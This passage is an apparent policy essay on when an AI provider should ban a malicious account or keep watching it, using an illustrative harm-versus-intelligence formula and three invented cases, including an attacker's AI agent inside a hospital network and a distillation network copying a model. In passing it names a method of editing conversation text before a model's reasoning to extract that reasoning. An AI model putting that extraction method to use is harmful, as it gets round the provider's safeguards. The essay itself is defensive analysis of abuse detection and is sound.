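A provider may lose its view into a malicious account by acting on what it sees. Stealth is the chance that the view survives the action. A ban almost always ends the view, so it has very low Stealth. A discreet warning to one victim has higher Stealth, which in the model means acting at lower stakes, so a provider should be more willing to warn than to ban. Persistence is the chance that the account will still be active and informative next week if the provider does nothing. That chance is poor with actors like the ScopeCreep hackers, who used each account for one small change, so a provider gains little by waiting. There was also little reason to wait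 with the dating-app studio, because it harmed about the same number of people each day and the stakes were unlikely to rise much.

The comparison breaks down because waiting can do more harm in a provider's case. Axelrod and Iliev's attacker loses only an opportunity when he waits, and he knows today's stakes before he decides. While a provider waits, its AI model may be helping to harm other people, and the provider may not learn how badly until later. A decision model for providers therefore needs to include the harm from each day of waiting.

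### A simple model with invented numbers

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers and isn't taken from any provider's practice. It measures everything in units of harm, so that a provider can compare intelligence with damage. V is the total harm elsewhere that extra intelligence from a long watch would help prevent, for example by leading to other accounts or letting victims protect themselves. Intelligence that nobody will act on adds nothing to V.

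Suppose a provider that watches an account for t days gains intelligence worth V(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where V is the value of everything it could eventually learn. The provider gains about 63 per cent of V after τ (tau) days and 95 per cent after three times as long. The account does harm h each day, and a ban would prevent a share s of it. Watching for t days therefore allows an amount of harm sht that an immediate ban would have prevented.

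Another moment of watching is worthwhile as long as intelligence is arriving faster than preventable harm. Intelligence arrives at a rate of (V/τ)e^(−t/τ) a day, which falls as time passes, while preventable harm stays at sh. The two are equal when

t = τ ln(V/(τsh)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. That is the best time to ban the account. If V is no greater than τsh, preventable harm exceeds the value of the intelligence from the start, and the provider should ban at once.

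Suppose V = 100, τ = 3 days and s = 1, so a ban would stop all the harm. If the account does harm of 5 a day, the best time to ban it is after about 5.7 days. The first day of watching yields intelligence worth about 28. The sixth yields a little over 5, slightly more than that day's harm, and the seventh less than 4. By day 20, the total harm would have cancelled out the value of everything the provider had learned.

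If the account does harm of 40 a day and a ban would prevent all of it, the provider should ban it immediately, because even at the start watching yields intelligence worth only 33 a day. If a ban would prevent only a quarter of that harm, the preventable part is 10 a day, and the provider should watch for about 3.6 days before banning. The right time to ban therefore depends on how well the ban would work as well as on how much harm the account does.

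### How the model can mislead

V should include only what a provider can't learn from a look-back review. A provider can easily set V too high by counting everything it expects to learn about the actor. Suppose stored conversations already contain intelligence worth 80 of the 100. V is then 20, and with harm of 5 a day, the best length of watch falls from 5.7 days to about 21 hours.

OpenAI wrote that one investigation gave it "unusually broad visibility" into a network of hackers linked to China, including their research and tool development. OpenAI disabled all their accounts. Investigators may be reluctant to give up such visibility, and they are rewarded more visibly for making discoveries than for preventing attacks.

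Why a ban would fail also matters. Suppose a ban would prevent only a quarter of the harm because the actor would probably return to the same service, where the provider would recognise him. The provider would then also keep about three-quarters of the intelligence, so V should fall from 100 to 25. With harm of 40 a day, the model again favours an immediate ban. A low s favours watching mainly when the actor would go somewhere the provider can't see, such as a competitor's model or one on his own computers.

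The formula treats harm as steady, but the harm from a break-in rarely is. A provider can allow for a sudden loss by multiplying its size by its daily probability. A 2 per cent chance each day of a loss of 2,000 equals steady harm of 40 a day, and calls for an immediate ban if a ban would prevent the loss. An analyst who watched such an account for a week would most likely see nothing happen, and might wrongly conclude that waiting had been safe. Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible harm such as a death, because later intelligence can't compensate the person who died.

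Learning may not slow as smoothly as the curve shows. Sometimes an analyst is waiting for a single fact, such as the name of the user's employer, that is equally likely to come out on any day. If she is sure it will come out eventually, after three days on average, another day of watching is worth as much on day ten as on day one. With V = 100, she should wait as long as the preventable harm stays below 33 a day. In practice she can't be sure. If she initially put the chance that it would come out at 50 per cent, six days without it should lower her estimate to about 12 per cent. Another day is then worth about 4, so she should stop if the harm is 5 a day.

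Every input is a guess, and some wrong guesses are much worse than others. Suppose the provider thinks an account does 5 of harm a day, but the true figure is 40. It watches for 5.7 days, gains intelligence worth 85 and allows 228 of harm, for a net loss of 143. If it makes the opposite mistake and immediately bans an account that does only 5 of harm a day, it misses a net gain of about 57. Errors in V matter less when harm is low, since halving V shortens the watch by only about two days. A provider that is unsure how dangerous an account is should therefore lean towards a ban.

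The share s also raises a moral question. A provider that sets s at a quarter assumes that three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway, because others would help the user if it didn't. Some would object that a company may not discount harm it helps cause on those grounds, just as a locksmith who knowingly opens a house for burglars isn't excused because another locksmith would have done it. On this view, s should be 1 for any harm the provider's own model helps cause, and the provider should immediately ban the account that does 40 a day after all.

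One reply is that victims care whether they are harmed, not whose model was used. If a ban would spare one of four potential victims and a short watch would spare three, a provider that bans at once keeps its conscience clear while two more people are harmed. This argument is serious, but it weakens when several companies use it. Four providers could each keep serving the same criminal because the other three would serve him anyway, even though a joint ban would stop most of the harm. A cautious provider could run the calculation twice, with its honest estimate of s and with s = 1. If watching looks worthwhile only with the first value, the case for it is weak.

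### Three invented cases

The table applies the model to three invented accounts. Each case starts with the law, because a provider cannot legally keep serving a user if sanctions forbid it, however useful the intelligence might be.

| Account | V | τ | Harm per day (h) | Share a ban would prevent (s) | Best time to ban | Best time if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda editor | 30 | 7 days | 2 | 0.5 | after 10 days | after 5 days |
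| Agent inside a hospital network | 200 | 1 day | 500 | 0.8 | at once | at once |
| Proxy network copying a model | 60 | 5 days | 10 | 0.2 | after 9 days | after 1 day |

The propaganda editor writes a weekly report for his superiors and polishes posts that hardly anyone reads. The harm is low and the next report may name accounts on other platforms, so watching him for about a week, mostly to see that report, is easy to defend even with s = 1. But these estimates hold only while he sticks to editing. If he asks for help finding a dissident's home address, he could do far more harm in a day, and the provider should ban him that day rather than wait for the report.

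In the hospital case, a criminal has an AI agent running commands inside the hospital's network. V is high because watching might reveal other victims, but it would have to be more than twice as large to justify even a moment's delay. If someone entered V = 1,000, the formula would give a watching time of 22 hours, which is a good reason not to use it to decide cases in which people could die.

The provider also learns less from the agent than it would from a talkative user. Anthropic estimated that the Chinese espionage operation of September 2025 needed people to step in at perhaps four to six important points in each hacking campaign. An analyst might wait hours for the criminal's next instruction while the agent copied patient records. Anthropic also describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, whose automated research and collection continued while they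 were away. Accounts like these can keep doing harm while the provider learns nothing about the people responsible.

The provider should stop the agent and call the hospital at the same time. The call should be quick because interrupting an attack can itself cause damage. According to NIST, some malware regularly contacts another computer and may erase or encrypt a machine's data when the contact fails. The stored record of the agent's commands may show what it installed, and the hospital's staff need that information more than the criminal's name.

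The proxy network is a harder case because it may replace banned accounts quickly and hide the lab behind it. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran such a service through a shell company with no obvious link to it, and SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought conversations with Claude from outside vendors. If a lab buys its transcripts, the provider could ban every account the lab holds and still not cut off the supply.

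However, copying a model can create safety risks as well as commercial harm. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when those answers contain little about either subject. The stronger model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Nine more days of Alibaba's campaign, at its average rate, would have supplied about 15 million more exchanges.

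The provider can lower h without closing the accounts. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it answers, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that precede Claude's reasoning, a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning. Measures like these apply to everyone, so the network's operator can't infer from them that the provider has found him.

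With them in place, a few days of mapping followed by a simultaneous ban seems reasonable. But the difference between nine days and one in the table is a reason for caution, because almost all of the case for a long watch depends on the assumption that bans don't work. That assumption is based on piecemeal bans, and a simultaneous ban might work much better. The provider also shouldn't treat every account in the network alike. If some of them run on stolen API keys, it should tell the keys' owners straight away.

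### Conditions for a justified watch

Before leaving an account open, a provider should be able to write down what it expects to learn, why it can't get that information from its existing records, and who will use it. If an analyst can write only that more information might be helpful, the provider should ban the account.

A named person should make the decision, preferably someone who isn't running the investigation. The Cipher Brief describes a lasting conflict between military action and intelligence collection, and a provider's staff may divide in the same way. Investigators may want another day, while enforcement staff want the account closed. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering a lead for each incident. The decision-maker also needs a deputy, because an account can become dangerous at any hour. NIST's 2012 guide suggests waiting perhaps 15 minutes for a reply before calling the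 next manager. When an agent is inside a company's network, the analyst on duty should be able to ban the account without calling anyone.

Each watch should have a time limit, after which the provider bans the account unless the decision-maker renews the watch. Nelson and colleagues give examples of temporary security measures that a team must remove within hours or within two weeks. Anyone who asks for a renewal should have to explain what the next few days will add. The intelligence a watch has already produced, however good, is not a reason to continue it. In the model, it lowers the value of continuing, because less remains to be learned.

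The provider should also decide beforehand which events will end the observation early. Sensible triggers include a new victim, access to someone's network, an attempt to locate a particular person, a physical test of a weapon, and signs that the user suspects he is being watched. Anthropic does something similar when it bans accounts once it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign. A company that sometimes delays bans should say so publicly and state the limits on the delay.

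While the account is open, the provider should block the most harmful help. Anthropic has published more about blocking than about any other condition here, and it recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. However, these are general safeguards that weren't made for watched accounts.

The provider should warn anyone it can identify who is in serious danger, even if the warning ends its observation of the account. Anthropic contacted the ShinyHunters affiliates' victims, but doing so in that case doesn't commit it to warning people whenever it leaves an attacker's account open.

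Someone outside the investigation should later audit every watch, including those that produced no findings. Nelson and colleagues recommend a report after each incident that records what happened, how the team responded and what it learned. Anthropic's September 2026 report doesn't appear to describe such an audit, a named decision-maker or a time limit for accounts that stay open during an investigation. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives totals for bans and appeals. A provider could also publish the number of watches it ended in each half-year, their typical length and the number of people harmed during them, without identifying any actor.

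Audits would also give the provider better estimates for its next decision. Suppose its investigators predicted intelligence worth 100 from each of 20 watches, and the auditors found an average of 40. With harm of 5 a day, that correction alone would cut the best length for a watch from 5.7 days to 2.9.
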